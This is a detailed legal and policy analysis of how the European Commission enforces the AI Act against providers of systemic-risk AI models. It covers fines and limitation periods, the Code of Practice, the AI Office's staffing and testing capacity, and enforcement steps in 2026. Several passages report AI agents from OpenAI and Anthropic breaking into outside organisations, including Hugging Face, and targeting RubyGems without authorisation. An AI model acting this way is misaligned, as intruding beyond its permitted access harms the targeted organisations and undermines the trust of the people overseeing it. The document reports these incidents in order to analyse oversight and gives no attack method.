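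If a provider sends a misleading answer on 15 September 2026, the Commission initially has until September 2031 to impose a fine. A further request about the same matter in March 2030 would move the deadline to March 2035. Another step in early 2035 could extend the deadline only to September 2036, the ten-year limit. If the provider had been in court for two years over one of the Commission's decisions, that limit would move to September 2038.

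A step restarts the limitation period only if it concerns the conduct in question. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and, according to Mätzler, asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. A provider could argue that a general questionnaire did not restart the period for an incident the questionnaire didn't mention. The Commission can avoid this dispute by naming the incidents it is examining.

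### Conduct between August 2025 and August 2026

The Article 55 duties applied to providers of new models a year before the Commission could impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) calls that year a grace period, although the duties were already binding. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* promises enforcement "including with fines" from August 2026 but does not state whether those fines can cover breaches from the earlier year.

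The Commission could argue that the legislators delayed its power to act without excusing earlier breaches. The Act has contained the duties and the 3% maximum since its publication in July 2024, so every provider could foresee both. Article 10 of the procedural regulation allows a fine within five years of the conduct and makes no exception for the first year.

The Commission could also cite *ArcelorMittal* (2011), in which the Court of Justice allowed it to use a newer regulation to fine participation in a steel-beam cartel that had ended before that regulation existed. The judges reasoned that the law had clearly defined both the infringement and the penalty before the conduct took place.

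Providers have the stronger argument that they cannot be fined, at least for conduct that ended before 2 August 2026. Article 113(b) of the AI Act applied Chapter V, which contains the duties for model providers, and the chapter on penalties from August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for those providers. The steel companies could already be fined when they formed their cartel, but model providers could not be fined during the first year of their duties. Article 49 of the EU's Charter forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so if no fine applied then, any fine would be heavier. The EU courts apply the Charter's rule to competition fines too.

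If a breach began before 2 August 2026 and continued after it, the Commission can fine the provider for the later part, though it probably cannot count the earlier months towards the infringement's duration. It can still use earlier events as evidence that the provider knew about a problem.

OpenAI's report on the RubyGems incident of May 2026, for example, was still missing in September, after the Commission's power to impose fines had begun. If Article 55 covered the models involved, being late did not end OpenAI's duty to report. OpenAI could reply that the breach was complete once the delay became "undue", but then a company would be better off never reporting than reporting late.

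The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to punish because it took place in July. The Commission could not fine OpenAI for the break-in alone if the company had corrected its testing practices by 2 August. If OpenAI was still running similar tests with the same weak isolation in September, the Commission could fine it for those weeks and use the July incident to prove negligence. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Reuters, 31 July) that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic.

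If a model was already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot fine the provider over that model for the duties' first year.

### Can the Commission impose daily penalties?

A periodic penalty payment is a sum that a company owes for each day it fails to obey an order. Article 101(1) refers to "the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment", and Articles 10 and 11 of the procedural regulation mention such payments. But no provision on models empowers the Commission to impose them, or sets their amount or the conditions for using them.

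Article 101's passing mention of periodic penalty payments is almost certainly not enough to let the Commission impose them. In *Könecke* (1984), the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The procedural regulation cannot provide that basis, because it can only implement the AI Act. The rest of Article 101 also suggests that the Commission can impose only fines, since the 3% maximum and the courts' power to change the amount apply only to fines.

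The phrase is probably left over from another law or an earlier draft. The same paragraph also mistakenly omits the verb "take" from "The Commission shall also into account commitments". When the legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they gave the Commission an express power to impose daily penalties for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but left Article 101 unchanged.

The lack of daily penalties limits how quickly the Commission can put financial pressure on a provider more than how much it can charge. At the maximum rate for AI systems, 5% of average daily turnover, daily penalties would take 219 days to reach 3% of a company's annual turnover. But they would grow every day, while a fine comes only after preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply. A provider might accept an eventual fine if it wants to delay a test of its model until it has released the next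 one.

If a provider still refuses access after paying a fine, the Commission can issue a new access decision and fine the provider again for disobeying it. Each fine requires its own findings and its own period for the provider to reply. The Commission could apply more immediate pressure by restricting sales of the model under Article 93(1)(c), since the provider would lose revenue every day, but it would have to show that the restriction was necessary and proportionate.

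## What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Commission has the same powers over every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed the Code of Practice. Signing affects how a provider shows that it meets its duties and how the Commission plans to supervise it.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, which has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright help all providers of general-purpose models comply with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few companies subject to Article 55.

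### Evidence of compliance, but no presumption

Under Article 55(2), a provider may "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate that it meets its duties. If officials ask how it assesses systemic risk, the provider can show that it carries out the Code's measures, so it does not have to design and defend its own method. The Commission can still conclude that the provider has not met its duties.

Harmonised standards have a stronger effect than the Code. They are technical specifications that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties that the standard covers. If a standard prescribed a way of encrypting stored weights, a provider that used it would count as compliant on that point unless the Commission proved otherwise. A provider that used the same encryption because it followed the Code would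 have good evidence of compliance, but no presumption of conformity.

LexisNexis wrongly states that following a code gives a presumption of conformity, as did an early version of the Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*. The institute's later analysis of enforcement correctly states that codes do not provide this presumption.

The right to rely on the Code may also be temporary, because Article 55(2) grants it only "until a harmonised standard is published". In its early introduction, the institute expected standards in August 2027 or later. Under the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office must first assess a standard as suitable, so publication alone may not create the presumption of conformity.

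The same paragraph of Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, although the Digital Omnibus removed the procedure for approving one. Under the new Article 56(6), in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion. A court would probably reject a strict reading in which no approved code exists and every provider must therefore prove compliance by other means, since that would make the right to rely on codes pointless. The Commission found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the Board has also confirmed its adequacy.

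That finding gives companies that follow the Code some protection. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without good reason. If a company carried out every measure in the Code, the Commission would also struggle to prove negligence, which it must do to impose a fine. The protection is much weaker against a request to reduce a systemic risk, because the Commission can make one without proving fault.

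### What the Commission expects from each group

A company signs the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by a senior executive or someone else with authority to bind the company. The European Commission says that providers that sign "signal their intent to adhere". Article 55(2) refers to providers that adhere to a code and does not mention signing, so a company that signs and then ignores the Code gains no legal benefit. A company that follows the whole Code without signing could argue that it adheres, but the Commission treats such a company as a non-signatory.

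The Commission says in its guidelines that it will give companies that follow the Code "increased trust" and focus on their adherence to it, because these companies are open about the measures they take. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The table combines the Act's requirements with the Commission's published expectations.

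| | Signatory of the Safety and Security chapter | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Way of showing compliance | Carrying out the Code's measures | Other adequate means, with arguments for why they are adequate |
| Documents for the AI Office | Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report | Report on how it intends to comply |
| Comparison with the Code | Not needed | Expected, for example as a gap analysis |
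| Requests for information and model access | Focused on adherence | Possibly more of them, and in more detail |
| Notification of models and reports of serious incidents | Required | Required |

The European Commission suggests a gap analysis as one way for a company that has not signed the Code to show how it complies with the Act. The analysis compares the company's measures with those in the Code and explains the differences. The Act does not require this format.

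The Commission sends non-signatories more requests for information because it knows less about how they comply. It may ask them for details of every modification to a model over its lifecycle. The additional requests fit the necessity test in Article 91. A question about server security may be unnecessary if the answer is already in a signatory's Framework, but necessary if the company has filed nothing.

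The AI Office was also more lenient with signatories in the first year. If they had not fully implemented the Code, it treated them as acting in good faith and promised to "not reproach them for violating the AI Act". That promise ended on 2 August 2026.

### Who has signed

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies. A copy of the Commission's page from April 2026 lists 28 signatories of the full Code, and a copy from September lists 21. The September copy omits eight small organisations and adds one. The Commission does not explain whether the eight withdrew.

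The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the full signatories. xAI, which makes the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, but it is in the same position as the full signatories under Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk.

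Meta has not signed the Code. In July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those they already have. This is legally correct, but the Code is far more specific than Article 55, so signatories make detailed promises where the Act lets them choose their methods.

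No major Chinese developer is on the list either. The absentees include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). They also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta and about 190 other organisations signed. According to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), signing EU codes would help these companies sell in Europe but might prompt China to restrict the export of their most advanced weights, while staying out raises their compliance costs and gives them no say in how the rules develop. The fear of Chinese restrictions is speculative, but a company might well hesitate to file detailed risk documents with a foreign regulator.

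Their absence matters because European companies increasingly use their models. According to Huxiu, Siemens is integrating Qwen into its software for managing products, and the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the model's size, so Huxiu is wrong that every advanced Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters has to meet the systemic-risk duties. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a 70-billion-parameter model would pass the threshold only after about 24 trillion tokens. If a Chinese model does pass it and is on the EU market, its provider must meet all the Article 55 duties, even if anyone can download the weights for free.

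Non-signatories send their compliance reports through a confidential EU platform. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether Meta or any Chinese provider has filed one.

### The signatory taskforce

Signatories can also join a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and most have. The AI Office must convene it at least once a year, but it has met more often than that, first in January 2026 and for the fourth time on 17 July 2026.

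Members of the Signatory Taskforce discuss how to apply the Code's commitments. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, they can comment on guidance documents, hear updates on what the regulator expects and gather views from outsiders. At the July meeting, the AI Office asked how information about a model's real-world use could help providers monitor it after release and reassess its systemic risks. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* notes that this information could complement the tests companies run before release.

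The taskforce cannot change the Act or the Code, but it has influence because Article 55 is vaguely worded. If the AI Office and the largest developers agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, their view will probably affect how officials judge Meta too, although Meta has no seat on the taskforce. The AI Office has published the taskforce's rules and membership and has promised to register its meetings, which gives outsiders some way to notice if the regulator and the companies grow too close. The AI Office must also still hold its formal public consultations.

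### Breaking the Code without breaking the Act

Some of the Code's commitments, such as Commitment 8 on a company's internal organisation, have no obvious counterpart in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing capacity, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

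The Commission cannot fine a signatory solely for breaking a commitment in the Code, because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act. For example, a signatory that tested its models thoroughly and protected them well, but never made anyone responsible for assurance, would break Commitment 8 but could not be fined for that alone.

Without an assurance function, the company can no longer cite the Code as evidence on this matter, so it would have to show that its risk management is adequate without one. The AI Office may investigate, since Article 89 lets it monitor adherence to codes. If it found that executives had overruled worried testers and nobody independent had checked the decision, the lack of an assurance function would help prove a breach of the duty to assess and mitigate risk. If the tests were sound and the company had acted on them, the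 Commission would have little basis for a case.

The company would be in a worse position if it had hidden the gap. Signatories must describe in their Frameworks how they allocate responsibility. If the company repeated a false description in reply to an Article 91 request, the Commission could fine it for the incorrect answer, though not for breaking the commitment.

Companies that advertise having signed the code also take on a risk under consumer law. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices covers traders who tell consumers they are bound by a code of conduct and then break a firm, verifiable commitment in it, if this is likely to affect what consumers buy. A promise to run a specific test might qualify as such a commitment, but a vague promise of a healthy risk culture is unlikely to.

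### A non-signatory with stronger safeguards

A company can refuse to sign the Code and still do more to protect the public than the Code requires. For example, it might give outside evaluators access to the model's internals and 60 business days to evaluate the model, three times the Code's usual period. That company complies with the duty to evaluate its model, and the Commission cannot penalise it for not signing the Code, which is voluntary.

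The provider's gap analysis should be easy to write, but it has to cover each duty separately. Article 55 requires both testing and prompt incident reporting, so excellent testing does not make up for slow reports.

A company that does not sign the Code would probably face more questions at first. EU law requires authorities to treat comparable cases alike unless there is an objective reason for a difference, and here the reason is that the Commission lacks information about the company. That reason largely disappears once the company has supplied as much detail as a signatory would. If the Commission still sent it twice as many requests as it sent a comparable signatory, the company could argue that officials were punishing it for not signing.

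### A signatory that leaves

A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, and neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance sets a penalty for doing so. The company then has to show compliance by other means. It could do this with little extra work by resubmitting its existing Framework with a list of the measures it no longer follows and its reasons for dropping them.

After a company leaves the Code, the Commission can still fine it for earlier breaches of the Act and can use the documents it filed as evidence. Any mitigation promises that the Commission has made binding by formal decision under Article 93(3) also stay in force, because they do not depend on the company's signature.

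A company could also fall outside the Code without withdrawing, by not signing an updated version. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update. The Commission has not explained what happens to a company that keeps to the old text. If the new version added measures against a recently discovered risk, following the old one would be poor evidence that the company had addressed that risk.

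Signatories can easily leave the Code, which limits how demanding it can become. If the AI Office proposed much stricter measures, several large developers could threaten to leave together, and if they left, officials would have to assess each company's own methods from scratch.

### Should signatories face lighter scrutiny?

The case for scrutinising signatories less is that the Code saves work for both sides. Signatories describe their methods in a common framework and file the documents without being asked, so officials can compare companies and spend their time on those they know least about. Christoph argues that if the AI Office visibly treats signatories and non-signatories differently, more providers will have a reason to sign. Meta, for example, would have to choose between signing and heavier scrutiny.

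The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models were involved in the incidents of 2026. If signing determined how closely officials examined a provider, these companies could get less attention than a non-signatory with a much weaker model. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The promise of trust could also attract providers that expect to do badly under close examination, since they have the most to gain from signing.

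The Code is more specific than Article 55, so officials who check a company's adherence to it line by line may find more faults than officials who ask only whether the company's security is "adequate". But officials who check against the Code may look only at what it covers, or accept the company's own account of its tests.

The Commission can avoid much of this problem by reducing paperwork, but not testing, for companies that sign. A company that has already filed a good Framework does not need to explain its methods again. The AI Office should decide whether to test a model itself based on what the model can do and how much harm a mistake in the company's assessment could cause. The guidelines allow this approach, and OpenAI and Anthropic have still faced questions about their incidents after signing.

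## Whether the AI Office has the staff and skill

To test the models it chooses, the AI Office needs staff, technical skill, computers, test software, and outside help with work its own staff cannot do. Each needs separate evidence, because a headcount does not show how many employees can test a model, and good engineers can do little without a secure place to work.

### People

The Office was meant to have 140 employees, including 60 who already worked for the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?*. It reached that number in 2026. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. In July, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had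 145 staff in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety.

Only 72 of the AI Office's 145 staff work in the two teams that enforce the Act. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists four other teams, which deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for the good of society. The enforcement teams also handle banned practices and transparency rules, so they do not spend all their time on models. The Digital Omnibus has also given the Office many more AI systems to supervise.

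Some reports give much lower numbers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people for the unit that evaluates models, close to the official 38 for AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which fits the size of either team but not both together. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined 71 for the two teams, one fewer than the total of the official's figures. The low numbers therefore most likely describe one team. The drop in AI safety staff from "over 40" in June to 38 in July could reflect departures or a different way of counting.

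The Commission has proposed 38 additional employees for 2027. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the EU "is now expanding" the Office by that number, but the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) estimates that about 40 contract jobs will open during 2027, mainly in the two enforcement teams. Most of these are probably among the 38 proposed posts. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the budget.

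The EU's 2027 budget has been approved, but the totals cited here do not show whether the 38 posts survived. The Council of the European Union's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) shows that in September the member states' governments proposed cutting €55 million from the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for much of the EU's work on AI, and expected "stable staffing levels" across the EU institutions. The Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse all the governments' cuts, according to EPRS's *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026). On 11 November, the two sides agreed to raise spending commitments by 2.2%, to €199.7 billion (EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027*, 2026). Parliament approved the budget later that month by 406 votes to 184 (The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026).

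The contracts are also short. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer, offers a one-year contract, nine months of it probation, renewable up to six years in total. Some of the Commission's large competition cases have lasted longer than six years, so a lawyer who helped open a case against a provider might have to leave before the final judgment.

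### Technical skill

Virkkunen told the Parliament that most of the AI safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The news site Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Other early recruits included Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK AI Security Institute. The Office also recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds in 2024.

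The Office struggles to compete for such people. Transformer found advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, which are lightly taxed, while technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment takes months, and Risto Uuk said that some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two employees left for the UK institute in 2025.

Staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who have tested frontier models. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is "very small" and that many of the best people move to the United States or to European cities other than Brussels. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* calls talent the "number one bottleneck".

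The search for a lead scientific adviser shows how slow hiring can be. Applications closed in December 2024, and the European Commission announced in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. He advises on subjects including model testing and evaluation. He researches verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as its designers specified. Nobody can yet do this for a whole frontier model, but the same rigour is useful in deciding what conclusions a test result supports.

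The 2027 recruitment notice lists ten technical specialisms, including the security of model weights, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), and biological and chemical risks. It also advertises jobs for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. If half of the 40 jobs went to technical people, the Office would gain about two for each specialism, so one resignation would halve the new expertise in that subject.

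### Computing and test infrastructure

The Commission has published much less about its computers than about its staff. The Office's computing needs depend on the kind of access it has to a model. If it tests a model through an API, the provider's computers do most of the calculation, but the Office still needs test tasks, simulated networks and secure storage for results.

If the AI Office took a copy of a model's weights, it would need hundreds of specialised chips for the largest models, and security as good as the developer's. The EU helps pay for public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, but these mainly serve open research, and their many outside users make them poorly suited to storing secret weights worth billions. For now, the Office will probably have to study weights on the provider's servers.

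Running the tests is fairly cheap. At the prices in the UK institute's December cyberattack test, 1,000 typical runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $168,000. Designing the tests is harder, and the institute needed outside help to prepare a single simulated network.

### Outside help

In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety. Five parts of the tender concerned particular kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and a sixth was for software to test AI agents. Contractors can give the Office access to experts it cannot hire, including people who are not EU citizens. But officials still have to judge the contractors' work, and there are few firms that can test frontier models and do not also work for the companies that make them.

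Inside the Commission, the Office can turn to the Joint Research Centre, whose staff already help to examine the algorithms of large online platforms. They therefore have experience supporting investigations, though checking how a platform recommends videos is quite different from testing whether a model can break into a network.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission. In June, Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The Commission could not have compelled access at that time. If ENISA found that a model could attack hospitals, the AI Office could cite the finding as a reason to investigate, but not as a substitute for its own evaluation.

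The EU also belongs to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph notes that its members are developing shared methods. A test that Japan has already checked could save the AI Office weeks of design work.

Closer cooperation with the UK institute is attractive because its work overlaps with the AI Office's. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible relations between them into four levels: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. Some separation seems necessary. Developers give the UK institute access voluntarily, and they might offer less if its raw results went directly to a regulator that can fine them. EU confidentiality rules also limit what the AI Office can share in return.

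### Compared with other teams

The UK AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. The AI Office's safety unit had 38 people a year later, and not all of them were technical. The institute also began with £100 million, about two and a half times the AI Office's €46.5 million at the exchange rates of the time.

The comparison makes the Office look weaker than it is, because the UK institute has no law to enforce and cannot compel developers to do anything. But the UK is well ahead in testing skill. Its institute hires people of nearly any nationality and pays above normal civil service rates, neither of which the AI Office can do under its current rules.

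Christoph writes that the Commission team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a larger staff than the AI Office and experience from competition cases. The largest platforms also help fund that team through an annual supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The AI Act has no such fee. Under the same fee, a provider with a net income of €100 billion could owe up to €50 million a year, more than the €46.5 million reported for the AI Office.

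### How many evaluations the Office could run

No public record shows how much staff time a full evaluation under Article 92 takes, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose the Office tests one model for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model with and without safeguards for 20 business days, the usual period under the Code of Practice. Two specialists per risk adapt existing tests, three per risk run them with the help of two engineers, and one per risk writes up the results.

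| Stage | Length | Technical staff | Technical person-weeks | Other person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the provider, AI Board's advice, access decision | 6 weeks | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Adapting the tests | 4 weeks | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Running the tests | 4 weeks | 14 | 56 | 0 |
| Analysis and report | 3 weeks | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| **Total** | **17 weeks** | | **106** | **18** |

The total of 124 person-weeks is about three years of work for one person, at 42 working weeks a year.

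If 25 of the 38 people in the safety unit are technical and can spend 40% of their time on evaluations, the unit would have 420 technical person-weeks a year for them, enough for about four full evaluations. The technical staff would spend the rest of their time reading companies' risk reports, following up incidents and answering questions from colleagues. The unit could not run two evaluations at once, because the testing stage alone would then need 28 technical people.

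The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

- If staff had only 20% of their time for evaluations, they could complete two a year. With 60%, they could complete six.
- With 20 more technical employees, the unit could complete about seven.
- If contractors did half of the technical work, it could complete about eight. That would take roughly ten full-time contractors, or €2 million a year at €200,000 each.
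- If each evaluation covered only one risk, it would need about 37 technical person-weeks, and the unit could complete eleven a year.

The estimate leaves out delays, such as when a provider challenges an access decision in court or a test has to be repeated. It also assumes that usable tests already exist. In the first year or two, the Office will probably complete fewer evaluations than estimated.

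Some providers could release a successor model within seventeen weeks. The Office can shorten the work by keeping its tests ready and agreeing the terms of access with each large provider in advance.

### Does the Office need 160 supervisors?

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain found that the Office's projected staff and budget appear inadequate, and recommended that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had earlier called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units.

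Whether Pour Demain's target of 160 staff is right depends mainly on how many models the EU wants to test. If 72 people can complete four full evaluations a year, 160 people with the same mix of skills could complete about nine. If five leading providers each released two major models a year, there would be ten to test. The target is reasonable if the aim is to test almost every major model from five providers, mostly with the Office's own staff. It is too high if contractors do much of the testing or if most evaluations cover a single risk. It may be too low if the Office also has to fight several court cases, or if its new responsibility for chatbots and other AI systems takes up much of the 72 people's time.

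The target also assumes that the Office can find and pay these people. Even if the two enforcement teams get all 38 proposed posts, they would have 110 people and need 50 more by 2030. The Commission has asked for 2,500 more specialists across the EU's institutions for 2028 to 2034, in fields including AI and IT security, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. Fifty would be only 2% of that request. But the member states have to agree to it, and they seem reluctant to spend more on the institutions, judging by Euronews' *EU institutions face budget cuts as member states scramble for money* (2026).

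Touzet proposes handling the shortage by concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, and the figures support this. Fully testing two models a year from each of three companies would require six evaluations and, at the same rate, about 108 staff. The two teams would have almost exactly that many with the 38 new posts.

If the AI Office concentrates its testing on the most capable models, it can miss other risky ones, because capability is only one part of risk. A slightly weaker model may need testing more urgently if its provider is about to publish the weights, since nobody can reliably recall them afterwards. The Office would need to keep some time free for such cases.

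The Office can also focus its legal work on a few companies less easily than its testing, because it must meet its deadlines for answering the scientific panel and national authorities however small the company is. The Commission's Legal Service would represent it in court, but officials who know the case would have to supply the facts and check the technical arguments. If two large providers sued at the same time, much of that work would fall on the 34 people in regulation and compliance.

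## What the Commission has done since the powers began

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information under Article 91. It had sent formal requests in August and October, and was still assessing the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not fined any provider or opened proceedings against one.

### The cooperative year

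From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office could ask providers about their Article 55 duties but could not compel an answer. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the Office's supervision in that period as "very cooperative". He saw it from the companies' side, but the Commission's preference for technical dialogues also suggests a cooperative approach.

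Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel to deal with dangerous models until its full powers began. The Commission believed that the AI Office could start acting on alerts in August 2025. But it did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of the twelve months before the full powers began.

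### The talks over access to Mythos

In spring 2026, the Commission sought access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. The Commission could not yet demand access, so it had to negotiate.

On 11 May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities (Sharecast News, 2026). The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by then, but those talks were at an earlier stage. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

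The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* concluded that EU regulators depended on companies volunteering access, which was true in May. OpenAI's offer was partly commercial, since the company wanted European businesses, governments and cyber authorities to use the same model. Such access does not necessarily include a version of the model without safeguards.

Responding to Anthropic for the Commission, Regnier said that once the powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". In June, Virkkunen gave a similar answer to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Pisonero Hernández quotes her in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* as writing that access would become mandatory "where necessary".

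Anthropic had offered ENISA access by then, and by 10 September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. The prospect of compulsory access may have encouraged Anthropic to cooperate, but the company also had other reasons, such as its reputation with European customers.

The Commission used no formal power in any of this, and ENISA's tests leave its power to demand access untried.

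### Notification of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in at Hugging Face and also disclosed it publicly, as Bastians and Herbosch note. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, still complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

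Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published its post before it notified the Office. The order matters less for the law than for Benifei's political point. Article 55 requires a company to report without undue delay, regardless of whether or when it makes a public announcement, so a report sent a few days after an announcement could still comply.

Anthropic also informed EU officials of unauthorised activity by its models, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The company had publicly disclosed on 31 July that its models had broken into three organisations, as Fortune reported that day. The Commission therefore had two serious cases to look into when its powers began two days later.

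### The formal requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. There were two sets of requests, which many accounts combine into one. The table follows the description Virkkunen gave to Euractiv.

| | Safety questions | Copyright and training-data questions |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Some providers of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies |
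| Subjects | Protection of models and infrastructure, access for outside evaluators, response to outside safety advice, monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules, including the public summary of training data |
| Main duties behind them | Article 55 | Article 53 |
| How the Commission chose | Left out some providers already in close dialogue with it | Included developers that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions |

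*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. That count is accurate for the two sets of requests together, but readers could take it to mean that the Commission was checking the safety of 30 frontier developers. The Commission has not published how many companies received the safety questions, but the number must be much smaller than 30 because few companies make systemic-risk models.

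Regnier also described two strands, one on safety and security and one on copyright and transparency, according to Agence Europe, a news agency cited by Cornelißen. Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which suggests that at least some of them received questions under both strands.

Mätzler also infers from the letters that the Office now expects a provider to have checked whether its model is a general-purpose model and whether it carries systemic risk, prepared its documentation, appointed a representative if it needs one, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

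The Commission's choice of recipients for the safety questions is harder to defend. Virkkunen said the Commission had not asked every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. Agence Europe reported that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. This saves work, but a company can be fined for a misleading answer to a formal request, and probably not for one given in an informal conversation. A provider in close dialogue could therefore face less legal risk than a competitor with safer models.

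OpenAI and Anthropic may have benefited. Both had just disclosed serious incidents, and the Commission said in September that it was in close contact with them. It did not say whether either company had received one of the August requests.

### Did OpenAI owe a report on RubyGems?

On 11 September, independent security researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, the public collection of software packages. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

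The researchers concluded that OpenAI's agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. If OpenAI is right, it probably had no serious incident to report.

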